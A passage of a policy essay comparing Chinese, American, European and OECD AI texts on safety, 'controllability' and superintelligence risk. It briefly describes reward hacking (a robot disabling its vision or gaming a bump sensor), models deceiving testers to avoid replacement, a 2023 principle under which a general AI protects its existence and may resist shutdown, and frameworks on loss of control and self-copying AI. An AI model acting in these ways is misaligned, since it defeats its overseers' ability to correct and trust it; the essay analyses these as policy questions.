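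Still, foreign readers noticed the clause. TechNode mentioned it as one reason for thinking that the Beijing text had more substance than the OECD's principles. Danit Gal, in the essay for Nesta, called the text's long-term outlook "unique among other global principles". It was certainly unusual, especially for a text with state backing, but not unique, because a few Western statements had already dealt with the subject, including the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017.

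### Avoiding a "malicious AI race"

Three places earlier, under "Harmony and Cooperation", the academy called for a global system of AI governance "so as to avoid malicious AI race". The odd word "malicious" presumably translates a Chinese expression for destructive competition. It isn't clear whether the drafters meant a race between companies or countries. The wording doesn't rule out other kinds of competition, probably because it couldn't when China's cabinet had called AI a new focus of international competition.

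The two clauses are related, because developers who fear losing a race have less time for safety research and more reason to ignore what it finds. Suppose two companies are each a few months from building a general AI, and researchers at one discover that their system deceives its testers. If that company stops to fix the problem, the other may finish first. The kind of research that "Long-term Planning" encourages would then have found the danger without preventing it. The academy didn't make this argument, and the race clause doesn't mention general AI. Zeng did make the connection in a 2026 newspaper interview, saying that AI must not turn into an "arms race" and that making superintelligence safe would require global cooperation.

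In 2019, the academy based the race clause on a different idea, the philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis". According to Gal, Zeng explained this as the Chinese principle of harmony, in which forms of life evolve together rather than compete. He thought it especially relevant to relations between people and machines. The "harmony" in the title may therefore refer to AI itself as well as to rival developers.

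### What the ministry's experts left out

The Governance Principles appeared 23 days after the Beijing text. They also end with a call for research on future risks, but they do not name general AI or superintelligence. The table compares the Beijing clause with the Chinese text of the Governance Principles (National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, 2019).

| | Beijing AI Principles | Governance Principles |
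|---|---|---|
| Place in the text | A principle of its own | The last sentence of "Agile governance" |
| Kind of AI | Augmented intelligence, general AI, superintelligence | "More advanced" AI of the future (未来更高级人工智能) |
| Request | Encourage continuous research and consider strategic designs | Keep researching and anticipating the potential risks |
| Purpose | AI that always benefits society and nature | AI that always develops in a direction that benefits humankind |

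Both English versions slightly change the meaning. New America's translation describes research on "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", which suggests gradual progress from existing systems. In the Chinese, "future" describes the AI, not the risks, and the comparative suggests a higher grade of AI that does not exist yet, which is a little closer to general AI. The English version under the name of the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence keeps this sense with "higher level of AI in the future", but it also calls the research "required", which has no equivalent in the Chinese.

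The committee's clause looks like the academy's with the names removed. Zeng, who worked on both texts, may well have proposed both. However, the committee had already started work by May, before the Beijing text came out, so its members may have chosen the vaguer phrase independently.

As far as is known, none of the people involved has publicly explained the difference, so any explanation is conjecture. The simplest is that the committee needed wording that all its members would accept, and "more advanced AI" would have been easy to agree on. The members from JD.com and Megvii worked for companies that sold ordinary AI products and had little to gain from a warning about superintelligence.

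The ministry's reputation may also have mattered. Eight months earlier, Tan had told legislators that fears of a robot takeover were misconceived. Mentioning superintelligence in a text that represented the ministry might have seemed to encourage those fears, a risk that an academy could take more easily.

A difference in audience is a less convincing explanation. The academy wrote partly for foreigners, who would have known the term "superintelligence", but the committee also published in English and called for international dialogue.

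The committee might also have preferred "more advanced AI" because it is a broader term. It includes systems that fall short of general AI but are still dangerous, and it avoids arguments about definitions. If so, we can infer little from the vagueness about how worried the members were. But the vagueness also means a developer can always claim that the term refers only to systems more advanced than its own.

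### How Zeng explained the subject

The state news agency Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) quotes Zeng on the need for global coordination, but not on superintelligence. Its summary of the principles covers employment, privacy and diversity but leaves out "Long-term Planning".

The nearest thing to an explanation is *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018), a paper from December 2018, five months before the release. It compares 27 sets of AI principles from universities, governments, companies and other organisations. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu chose keywords for ten topics, used a language model to find words with similar meanings, and counted how many topics each text mentioned. Their keywords for general AI and superintelligence were "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence".

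They found that most of the texts did not cover the subject, and recommended "Long-term strategic design for AGI and ASI" (artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence). They argued that planning would give people a clearer view of the future and let them prepare for potential risks. Their argument does not estimate when general AI might arrive or explain how it might cause harm.

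"Long-term Planning" in the Beijing text repeats this recommendation in nearly the same words. The paper's other two recommendations, more attention to safety and a "harmonious" approach to humans and future AI, also have counterparts there. Enmeng Lu, the paper's second author, helped to draft the Beijing text. The clause therefore fills a gap that Zeng and Lu had found in other people's principles. The Governance Principles have the same gap, at least by the paper's original keywords, because "more advanced AI" matches none of them.

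The keyword list also suggests what Zeng meant by "controllability". Zeng and colleagues listed the word with "under control" and "human control" as keywords for safety. They treated security as a separate topic, which covered cyberattacks and confidentiality. So when Zeng included "controllability" in the Beijing text a few months later, he was probably thinking more of human control of AI than of dependence on suppliers. This is evidence only about Zeng, and he made the list to analyse English texts, where safety and security are different words.

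### General AI as a living being

Zeng's later work explains why the clause includes augmented intelligence. *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, a set of Zeng's slides from November 2020, groups general AI, superintelligence and augmented intelligence as "Super Intelligent Conscious Living Becomings". According to the slides, people could become such beings by adding machinery to themselves, and machines could do so by becoming more like humans. The Beijing clause lists the same three things. Few other people would have grouped them together, which is further evidence that the clause was Zeng's.

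The slides also give an example of a badly specified goal from food delivery platforms in China, which used an algorithm that set riders' schedules and fined them for being late. If some riders went faster, the algorithm held others to the same speed, and riders could get killed breaking traffic rules to keep up. The system had no understanding of what speeding meant for a rider. Zeng followed this with a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. For Zeng, then, the problem could arise in a simple scheduling program, long before superintelligence.

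But Zeng did not present the Beijing text as mainly about general AI. In a chart of different visions for AI, he put both sets of 2019 principles under "AI for Sustainable Development". Organisations known for their work on advanced AI, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), appear under other headings.

Zeng gave fuller definitions in 2023 in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, of which he was a main drafter. The *Principles* define general AI as reaching the human level in all cognitive functions, and superintelligence as exceeding it in all of them. They say both "have life", unlike existing AI, which they call machine intelligence. These definitions are more demanding than the usual ones, since most researchers would count a system as general AI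 if it could do nearly everything a person can, whether or not it was alive.

Treating AI as alive also makes it harder to call AI "controllable". Under the 2023 principles, a general AI should protect its own existence as long as it does not endanger humans or other intelligent beings, and humans should respect its autonomy. A legal decision could still end its existence if it broke the rules. But an operator who switched off a harmless system because it was expensive would violate the principles, and the system would have grounds to resist. The official slogan does not allow for such resistance. The principles include safety requirements and legal constraints, but they rely heavily on empathy and altruism.

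In 2023 Zeng warned the UN Security Council about extinction, saying that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind" (quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). He also signed both an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

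In a January 2026 interview with the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, Zeng described general AI, as people currently use the term, as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence. He said that only superintelligence was close to a living being, with its own consciousness and actions that people would find hard to understand and harder to control. He may have changed his mind, or he may just have been reporting how other people use the term.

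Zeng told the newspaper that the core risks of superintelligence were failed alignment and loss of control. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) published English excerpts that omitted that sentence but included his view that training AI on human feedback would probably not work for superintelligence, and his preference for slowing down a little to make AI safe. These remarks are far more specific than anything in the 2018 paper or the Beijing text, but he made them seven years later, after researchers had caught language models deceiving people to avoid being replaced. It would be wrong to assume that two sentences from 2019 meant all of this.

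### Other Chinese concern before 2020

Zeng was not entirely alone. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces Chinese interest in catastrophic AI risks to "a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s". The paper draws on interviews with dozens of people, so its claim is probably well founded, but it does not say which scientists were in the group at that time.

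The people they profile mostly became known for such warnings later. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, said in 2024 that people had found a way to create a far more powerful "new species" and would be eliminated if they did nothing. Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind the Governance Principles, later co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led work in 2019 on a set of AI principles that said AI should be "safe/secure and controllable". That phrase was already the official slogan, so its use isn't evidence of concern about superintelligence.

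The clearest other statements before 2020 came from outside the government. The signatories of the 2018 Shanghai initiative wanted oversight of machines that improve or copy themselves, and Tencent's research institute wanted any future general AI or superintelligence to serve humanity. Both show that people in Chinese industry could raise the subject in public.

### One drafter's interest, with official tolerance

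The wording of "Long-term Planning" mainly reflects Zeng's interest. It repeats a recommendation from his paper and lists the three kinds of intelligence he grouped together elsewhere, and a ministry committee dropped those terms when it wrote its own version. Zeng also had a professional reason to take general AI seriously, since his field is AI modelled on the brain, and he later became chief scientist of a self-described platform for building general AI.

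The endorsements of the Beijing text by Tsinghua University, Peking University and others are weak evidence of their views on general AI and superintelligence. The institutions endorsed all fifteen principles together, most of which were uncontroversial, and the last one did not commit them to any action.

The science ministry's role is better evidence of official interest. A research centre under the ministry supported the 2018 paper as part of a project on the social ethics of AI. TechNode inferred from the ministry's backing of the academy that the ministry had "very likely" approved the Beijing text for publication. The ministry therefore knew, or could easily have known, that Zeng wanted planning for superintelligence, and it still chose him for its expert committee. Officials evidently didn't consider the subject embarrassing or forbidden.

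But officials who tolerated the subject were not necessarily concerned about it. Had they been seriously worried, they could have funded research on the risks of general AI, or at least assigned an agency to follow the subject. The Governance Principles include neither measure. Singer and colleagues date the first significant appearance of catastrophic risk in Chinese policy to 2021, when Xue's committee published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. If they are right, the 2019 clauses were not a significant appearance of that risk.

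## How did this differ from the way Western documents treated AI accidents?

In October 2016, nine months before the State Council finished the 2017 Plan, American officials wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system without good reason to think it "safe and controllable". They used the phrase more narrowly than the State Council did. Much of their account of what could go wrong came from researchers who studied why particular machines accidentally cause harm. The State Council was mostly concerned with how AI would affect the country.

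### Five ways for a cleaning robot to fail

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of real AI systems. The six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Nothing has to break for an accident in their sense to happen. A designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the finished system produces "harmful and unexpected results". They described five problems with the help of an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

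- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for an office free of messes, so it disables its own vision and finds none.
- Scalable oversight: people can't check every decision, and the robot throws out a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
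- Distributional shift: it learns to clean an office, then uses the same methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Each problem has a cause that an engineer can look for. Side effects and reward hacking happen because the designers gave the robot the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when the designers know the right objective but it is impractical to check the robot's behavior against it often enough. Bad exploration and distributional shift can do harm even when the objective is right, because the robot has learned from too little experience or the wrong kind.

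Knowing the cause of an accident doesn't guarantee that designers can prevent it. They could penalise the robot for breaking vases, but they can't list everything else it might break. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising any change to the room, by subtracting from the reward a distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between its present state, *s*ᵢ, and its initial state, *s*₀. A robot with this penalty would also try to stop people from changing the room. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may well drop it.

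"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately covered only accidents. It supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy but treated these as separate subjects, and it noted that people often called accident prevention "AI safety". The Chinese word *anquan* covers much of what the paper left out.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) also set superintelligence aside, arguing that extreme scenarios led to "unnecessarily speculative discussions" and that researchers could make more progress on practical problems with existing methods. However, harm caused by a superintelligent system with a badly specified objective would still be an accident by the paper's definition, and the paper predicted that its five problems would matter more as AI became more capable. The accident framing is therefore compatible with concern about long-term risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*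 (2026) uses the same categories to analyse threats to civilisation.

A more serious limit is that the definition depends on what the designer wanted. If a company designs a camera to track people and it does, no accident has occurred under this definition, even if the people object. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real cases and found aspects of each that the technical categories did not adequately address.

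### What American officials took from the paper

Amodei spoke at a 2016 workshop on AI safety that the White House helped organise. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, then reprinted all five robot examples in its report to the public, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

The report's chapter on safety uses the phrase "safe and controllable". The NSTC wrote that practitioners should not deploy a system if they lack "justified confidence" that it has these qualities. Here "controllable" describes a particular system, the people who build and deploy the system judge whether it qualifies, and a system that fails should not be deployed. The 2017 Plan's uses of the word have none of these features. But the NSTC gave no agency the power to stop a deployment, so its rule was only advice.

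The NSTC was also specific about how systems fail. A system may work in the "closed world" of a laboratory and then meet situations in the open world that its designers did not anticipate. The report's example is a program that captioned photographs accurately most of the time but labelled some close-ups of dark-skinned people as gorillas. Andrew Moore, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, recommended drawing up a long list of bad outcomes and designing a test for each one. The 2017 Plan contained no such list, so the testers whom the State Council wanted to employ would have had trouble following this advice.

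For remedies, the NSTC turned to engineers who build aircraft, power plants and bridges. These engineers know how to make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The NSTC thought AI was still partly a craft and would become more predictable as it matured into an engineering discipline. It preferred to start from existing regulations, such as those for cars and aircraft, and wanted regulators to look for ways to make new rules less costly for innovators.

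The NSTC was more explicit about superintelligence than any of the four main Chinese texts. It described a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better ones, which design better ones still. In the worst version, people could no longer understand or control the machines and might go extinct. But the NSTC concluded that these long-term worries "should have little impact on current policy".

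One reason was that the NSTC agreed with what it saw as the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. President Obama similarly told *Wired* that "we're still a reasonably long way away", according to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

The NSTC's other reason was that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. Work on existing problems of security, privacy and safety would prepare the government for more extreme ones. That is reasonable for research on robustness, which is useful in either case, but it fails for any measure that makes sense only if the danger is real, such as a limit on how far an AI system may rewrite itself.

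The computer scientist Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to the report's comparison of AI with advances in mobile computing. He suspected that the comparison was a deliberate understatement, meant to avoid alarming the public. That was a guess about motives, but officials in Beijing could have had the same reason for writing vaguely about "more advanced" AI.

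### The American plan for long-term safety research

The NSTC released a second document in the same month, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), to set priorities for federally funded research. One of the plan's seven strategies was to ensure the "safety and security" of AI systems. A Chinese translator would probably have to use one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security".

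The National Science and Technology Council wanted assurance that a system would operate "in a controlled manner" before it came into wide use. It listed four difficulties: environments too complex to test fully, systems that keep learning after release, goals that don't match what the programmer intended, and differences in how people respond to a system. It also said that for people to trust a complex system, it should be, among other things, "recoverable", meaning that the user can take back control when desired. None of the four main Chinese texts is as definite about human control, although China's industry alliance included a similar requirement in its draft pledge of May 2019.

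The strategy ends with a paragraph on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". The NSTC wrote that AI systems might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which the software makes substantial changes to itself. It called for four kinds of research:

- architectures in which a system monitors whether its behaviour still fits its designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
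- methods for a system to infer what its users value or intend
- frameworks of values that provably survive when a system modifies itself

This is much more detailed than the Beijing AI Principles, which call for research on the risks of superintelligence without suggesting what to study. Confinement and tamper-proof values would have been of little use with the AI systems of 2016, so this research made sense mainly as preparation for future systems. In its other report, the NSTC thought such systems should have little effect on policy, but it also supported research on longer-term capabilities, so the two reports can be reconciled. American officials were willing to have scientists study the problem but not to regulate because of it.

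The next administration kept the paragraph word for word in *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) and added that methods for evaluating and containing AI must "scale to match the capability and complexity of AI". This update came out within days of China's Governance Principles. The Chinese committee released the Principles on 17 June, and EPIC's *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan* (2019), a notice from an American privacy group, is dated 21 June.

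Most of the new safety material was about attackers. The officials wrote that the ways people could make AI systems misbehave had become clearer since 2016. An attacker might alter an image to fool a classifier, corrupt a system's training data, or extract private information from a trained model.

The update also lists what federal agencies had done about safety and security since 2016. The transport department had issued guidance on automated vehicles, the intelligence and defence research agencies had announced three programmes to counter attacks on AI, and the defence department had committed itself to leading in "military ethics and AI safety". Nothing on the list deals specifically with self-improving systems. The agencies may have funded such work elsewhere, but the officials evidently had no major programme to report.

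### Europe and the OECD

The European texts appeared closer in time to the Chinese principles and resemble them more. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), published on 8 April by the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI, sets seven requirements, including "technical robustness and safety". Under this requirement, systems should be secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong, so that people can minimise "unintentional harm". The requirement briefly uses the accident framing but does not explain how accidents happen.

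Human oversight is a separate requirement, and the group named three forms of it. A person may take part in each decision ("in the loop"), monitor the system as it runs ("on the loop"), or decide whether and how to use it at all ("in command"). The Chinese principles call for controllability but do not set out different forms of human oversight.

The group had members who took extreme risks seriously. According to *EU Ethics Guidelines published* (2019), by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, the 52 experts included CSER co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and two other people from the centre contributed advice. None of the seven requirements mentions general AI or superintelligence. In the full guidelines, a footnote to a short passage on longer-term concerns gives both as possible examples and adds that many people consider them unrealistic. The group suggested reassessing these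 concerns regularly. Tallinn's position was a little like Zeng Yi's on the Chinese committee, since each belonged to a group whose final text was much more reserved on the subject than he was.

The OECD adopted its principles in May 2019, a few days before the Beijing text appeared. They contain nothing about general AI or superintelligence. The OECD's commentary on safety, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, goes beyond accidents and recommends managing the risks of foreseeable misuse and of using a system for purposes its designers did not intend. It also notes that poor digital security can make a car or a home appliance physically unsafe, which is a good reason for treating the two senses of *anquan* together. OECD members revised the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in May 2024, partly in response to generative AI, so current copies differ from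 the 2019 text.

### The texts side by side

| | American reports and plans | EU guidelines and OECD principles | 2017 Plan | Chinese principles of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Design errors, unfamiliar conditions, attackers | Unintended failures, attackers, foreseeable misuse, violations of rights | Social disruption, misconduct by companies, threats to national security | Unreliable systems, attackers, misuse |
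| Who must be in control | Developers before release, users during operation | People who oversee the system | Mainly the state, over the development of AI | Not specified |
| How failure is explained | Wrong goals, limited oversight, poor learning, a changed environment | Mostly as a lack of robustness | Not explained | As a lack of qualities such as robustness |
| Remedies | Testing, safety engineering, research | Human oversight, fallback plans, traceability, risk management | Monitoring, evaluation, accountability, penalties | Better technology, education, accountability |
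| Long-term risk | "Little impact" on policy, but research on self-improving systems | Reassessment (EU), no mention (OECD) | An unexplained reference to "robot alienation" | Research on superintelligence (Beijing) or "more advanced" AI (the ministry's committee) |

The biggest difference is that the American texts describe how AI systems fail, while the Chinese principles list the qualities a good system should have. Such a list gives developers little help in finding out why a system misbehaves. The European texts are closer to the Chinese principles in this respect, so the contrast is partly between research plans and statements of principle.

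The American plans, the EU guidelines, the OECD principles and both sets of Chinese principles all call for robust systems whose actions people can trace or audit. Most also call for systems that people can understand. A company that met the EU group's requirement for technical robustness would also have satisfied much of the Chinese committee's clause on safety and controllability.

Chinese and Western governments were also anxious not to slow the technology down. The NSTC worried about the cost of regulation, and the State Council wanted safety rules for self-driving vehicles partly so that companies could put the vehicles to use sooner.

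One similarity is so close that the Chinese drafters probably borrowed from the Americans. In the 2017 Plan, the State Council named five things that tests of AI should cover. In the research plan nine months earlier, the National Science and Technology Council had listed things that standard AI metrics should measure. Its list contains all five of the Chinese items in the same order:

| American research plan, October 2016 | 2017 Plan |
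|---|---|
| Accuracy | |
| Complexity | Complexity |
| Trust and competency | |
| Risk and uncertainty | Risk, uncertainty |
| Explainability | Interpretability |
| Unintended bias | |
| Comparison to human performance | |
| Economic impact | Potential economic impact |

The State Council probably borrowed from the NSTC's list, though the resemblance could be a coincidence. Borrowing would explain why economic impact, which has little to do with safety, appears in the State Council's paragraph on safety supervision, because the NSTC's list was in a chapter on benchmarks for AI in general. The 2019 white paper from China's information security standards committee also described the difficulty of testing AI in terms very similar to the NSTC's.

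If the State Council used the American plan, it also had access to that plan's paragraph on self-improving systems, three pages before the list of metrics. The State Council included nothing recognisably like it, unless "robot alienation" was a very brief reference to the same problem.

### One delivery robot, three failures

Suppose a Chinese city buys delivery robots from a foreign supplier. The robots ram obstacles because their designers rewarded them for speed, the supplier can disable any of them remotely, and somebody uses one to follow a person home.

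The accident framing works best for the example of a delivery robot that rams obstacles. Suppose the designers give the robot 300 points for a delivery and subtract one point for every second it takes. If a crate is blocking the pavement, going round it takes 12 seconds and pushing it aside takes 4, so the robot earns 8 more points by ramming it. The objective counts only delivery and speed, so any damage to the crate is a negative side effect.

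A five-point penalty for each collision would not change the result, because the robot would still come out 3 points ahead. A ten-point penalty should make it go round, but only if the robot registers the collision. If it has a bump sensor, it might reward hack by learning to push just gently enough not to set the sensor off. The designers could also get the penalty right for crates, but the robot might not recognise a pram because there were none in its training.

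The Chinese texts cover the ramming in more general terms. A robot that hits things is neither reliable nor robust, so it falls short of the Governance Principles, and its designers would be accountable under the 2017 Plan. But an inspector with only these texts would have no particular reason to examine the reward. He might send the robot back for better sensors, even though it could already detect the crate.

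The remote switch looks like a safety feature in the accident framing, because someone has to be able to stop a robot that is ramming prams. For a Chinese official who had worked on the procurement rules, the same switch would be the main danger, because the supplier or its government could use it to halt the city's deliveries during a trade dispute. China's 2018 standard for safe and controllable products forbids suppliers to manipulate a product without authorisation or to cut off supply maliciously. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does not cover a supplier deliberately using the switch, because that is not an accident. The American plans cover hackers who might seize the switch, but their safety chapters don't cover a supplier who legitimately holds it.

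The two approaches could work together here. The city could require a switch that lets its own staff, but not the supplier, stop a robot. The EU group's idea of a human "in command" supports having the switch, but the group's concern was that a person should be in charge, and the city also cares a great deal about who that person is.

If a jealous ex-husband uses the robot to follow someone, the accident framing doesn't apply, because the robot is doing exactly what its user wants. Better training would only make it better at following people. Other Western texts do cover this use. The OECD treats it as foreseeable misuse, and the EU group has a separate requirement on privacy. The Chinese committee's Governance Principles also call for protecting privacy and prohibiting malicious use, so the ex-husband would be violating them too.

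The 2017 Plan encouraged the police to use AI and proposed no check on them. A robot that followed a suspect on police orders could be "controllable" in the sense that the state controlled it. The US National Science and Technology Council, by contrast, acknowledged that the state could be the source of harm. Its report discussed evidence of racial bias in the risk scores that some American judges used, and it recommended that federal agencies verify systems that make important decisions about individuals. That recommendation would not stop an American police force from using such a robot.

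### Did China take long-term risk more seriously?

The Beijing AI Principles are the best evidence that the Chinese treatment differed. They mention superintelligence and devote a separate principle to long-term risk, while the OECD had said nothing on the subject a few days earlier and the EU group had put it in a footnote. Among statements of principle from the spring of 2019, the Beijing text seems to show the most concern about long-term risk.

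But the Beijing text came from an academy, and a fair comparison of governments has to start with their own plans. In those, the United States clearly gave more attention to the safety of self-improving AI. Its research plan named such AI and four lines of research that might make it safe. The State Council's plan came later and had more authority in China than the American plan had in the United States, but it contained only two words that might refer to anything similar, and their meaning is unclear.

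| Kind of text | Western example | Chinese example | Which shows more concern about long-term risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National plan | US research plan, 2016 and 2019 | 2017 Plan | The American plan, by a wide margin |
| Principles from expert groups with official status | EU guidelines | Governance Principles | About equal, and neither shows much |
| Other principles | OECD principles | Beijing AI Principles | The Beijing text |

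The last comparison is the least even, because governments adopted the OECD principles and none adopted the Beijing text. When dozens of governments have to agree on a text, they tend to remove anything contentious. The academy behind the Beijing text had one determined drafter and did not need that agreement, so it could more easily keep contentious points.

The NSTC described the danger of superintelligence, said that superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy", and then asked for research. No main Chinese text dismisses the danger, but that doesn't count in China's favour, because the State Council hadn't clearly raised it and so had no need to dismiss it. When a senior Chinese scientist, Tan Tieniu, did raise it in a 2018 lecture to the legislature, he was at least as dismissive as the NSTC.

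Neither government showed much sign of acting on the problem. The American plan was meant to guide public spending, which makes it better evidence of concern than a voluntary principle, but it included no budget for long-term safety. Claims that only one of the two countries took superintelligence seriously in these years rest on a few paragraphs from each.

### Was "controllable" only a political word?

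The comparison could also support the opposite conclusion, that Americans meant engineering when they wrote "controllable" and the Chinese meant politics. This is nearly right for the 2017 Plan, which doesn't explain how a machine might fail. The plan's list of things to measure seemed to be its best evidence of an interest in technical safety, but that evidence is weaker if the drafters took the list from an American chapter on benchmarks, because they could have copied it without thinking much about its purpose.

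In the Chinese texts of 2019, "controllable" was at least partly an engineering term. Both sets of principles list controllability next to reliability and robustness, which are engineering qualities that the EU group also asked for. The industry alliance's draft pledge includes a takeover clause that an inspector could test, which a purely political slogan would not need, and the clause is very close to what the NSTC meant by "recoverable".

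American documents also had political aims. The National Science and Technology Council recommended monitoring AI progress in other countries, and the 2019 update cites an executive order on "maintaining American leadership" in the field. But the American documents usually covered these aims and safety in separate chapters, and left the effect of AI on jobs to another report. The State Council put jobs, social ethics and safe and controllable AI into one sentence. A Chinese official could therefore use "controllable" in both an engineering and a political sense without noticing any conflict, while an American official would normally have used a different word for each.

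## Which meaning of "controllable" has later Chinese policy borne out?

Chinese policy since 2019 gives some support to each reading of "controllable", but some of the supporting documents carry much more force than others. Human control over machines appears in ethical norms, technical guidance and a July 2026 speech by Xi Jinping. The rules that bind companies mostly concern what AI produces. Independence from foreign suppliers is still a major goal, but the leadership uses a separate phrase for it.

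### A right to stop the machine

The committee behind the Governance Principles issued a longer text, the *Ethical Norms*, on 25 September 2021. According to its opening lines, it was meant to carry out the 2017 Plan and put the Governance Principles into practice in more detail, which makes it the closest thing to an official commentary on the earlier documents.

One of the six basic requirements in Article 3 is to make AI *kekong kexin* (可控可信), "controllable and trustworthy". The committee explained this mostly through rights. Humans should have full power to make their own decisions, and they have the right to:

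- choose whether to accept a service that AI provides
- withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time
- halt the operation of an AI system at any time

The sentence ends with a demand that AI always remain under human control, and it doesn't mention suppliers or forbidden content. The committee wrote this 14 months before ChatGPT's release, so it wasn't reacting to the chatbots that later made the subject popular.

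In 2019 the committee used "controllable" and *anquan* together as the title of a principle. In 2021 it also separated the two words, moving *anquan* to a requirement about privacy and personal data and giving controllability its own requirement.

The committee gave "humans" the right to halt a system without specifying which humans. Presumably a passenger should be able to stop a self-driving taxi, but a patient should not be able to switch off a hospital's scheduling software for everyone else. Under Article 16, suppliers should give users a simple way to leave an AI mode. Under Article 17, they should also be ready to help "relevant parties" intervene in a system in accordance with the law. Those parties could include a regulator, so Article 17 could support either human control or state control.

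For developers, Article 12 mostly repeats the list of qualities from 2019. It adds that systems should become verifiable and predictable, but still only "gradually". The norms contain no penalties, and the committee left companies and institutions to write more specific norms if they wished.

### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

In its 2019 white paper, the standards committee TC260 defined controllability mainly as preventing people from abusing AI. In its first AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. None of the four main texts of 2017 to 2019 describes anything like this.

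Framework 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. TC260 added that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence and then seek power. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert interpretation on the regulator's website described the danger as a threat to human survival.

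*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that an appendix on trustworthy AI puts loss of control first. The appendix calls for human control at the critical stages of an AI system, so that people make the final decision. For "extreme situations", the framework suggests circuit breakers and one-click control. Presumably, a circuit breaker would cut off a system automatically when the system crossed some limit, while one-click control would leave the decision to a person. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* also lists a way to return to an earlier version of a model during development. The 2017 Plan did not include any means of switching a system off.

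These switches work best on a system that one company runs on its own computers. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a developer cannot shut down a copy running on somebody else's machine. TC260 warned that defects in such models can spread to everything built on them and that criminals can retrain them. It proposed assessing more carefully how flaws spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

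Framework 2.0 applies "loss of control" to knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as well as to machines. Terrorists might obtain that knowledge by misusing an AI system that answers their questions exactly as asked. The framework covers nearly thirty risks, including a large fall in demand for traditional labour. Employment was also the near-term worry mentioned alongside "safe and controllable" in the 2017 Plan, so TC260 seems to have added runaway AI to the earlier dangers while keeping most of them.

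Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes, and wrote that it had brought existential risks into "policy considerations". But the framework is not binding. In January 2025, TC260 had published a draft list of 24 current and planned standards for carrying out the first framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes that loss of control was among the planned subjects, but that it was unclear whether anyone was writing the proposed guide to guardrails against it. By October 2025, China had put standards for labelling AI-generated content into effect.

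### Chips and software have their own phrase

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi told officials to master high-end chips and foundational software and to build an AI hardware and software system that is *zizhu kekong*, or independently controllable. In a later passage on risk, he called for ensuring the "safety, reliability, and controllability" of AI.

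Xi also made two separate demands in 2018, but used "controllable" in only one of them. In 2025 the word appears in both, once for technology that China must own and once for dangers it must manage. If the three-part formula were about foreign suppliers, the second demand would add very little to the first.

In DigiChina's collection of expert comment on the session, Paul Triolo explains *zizhu kekong* as a response to American export controls and the fear of falling behind. Even specialists can fail to distinguish the two "controllable" phrases. Another contributor, Kevin Neville, lists "controllability" alongside "self-reliance" as a reaction to pressures such as the chip controls, without specifying which of the two phrases he means.

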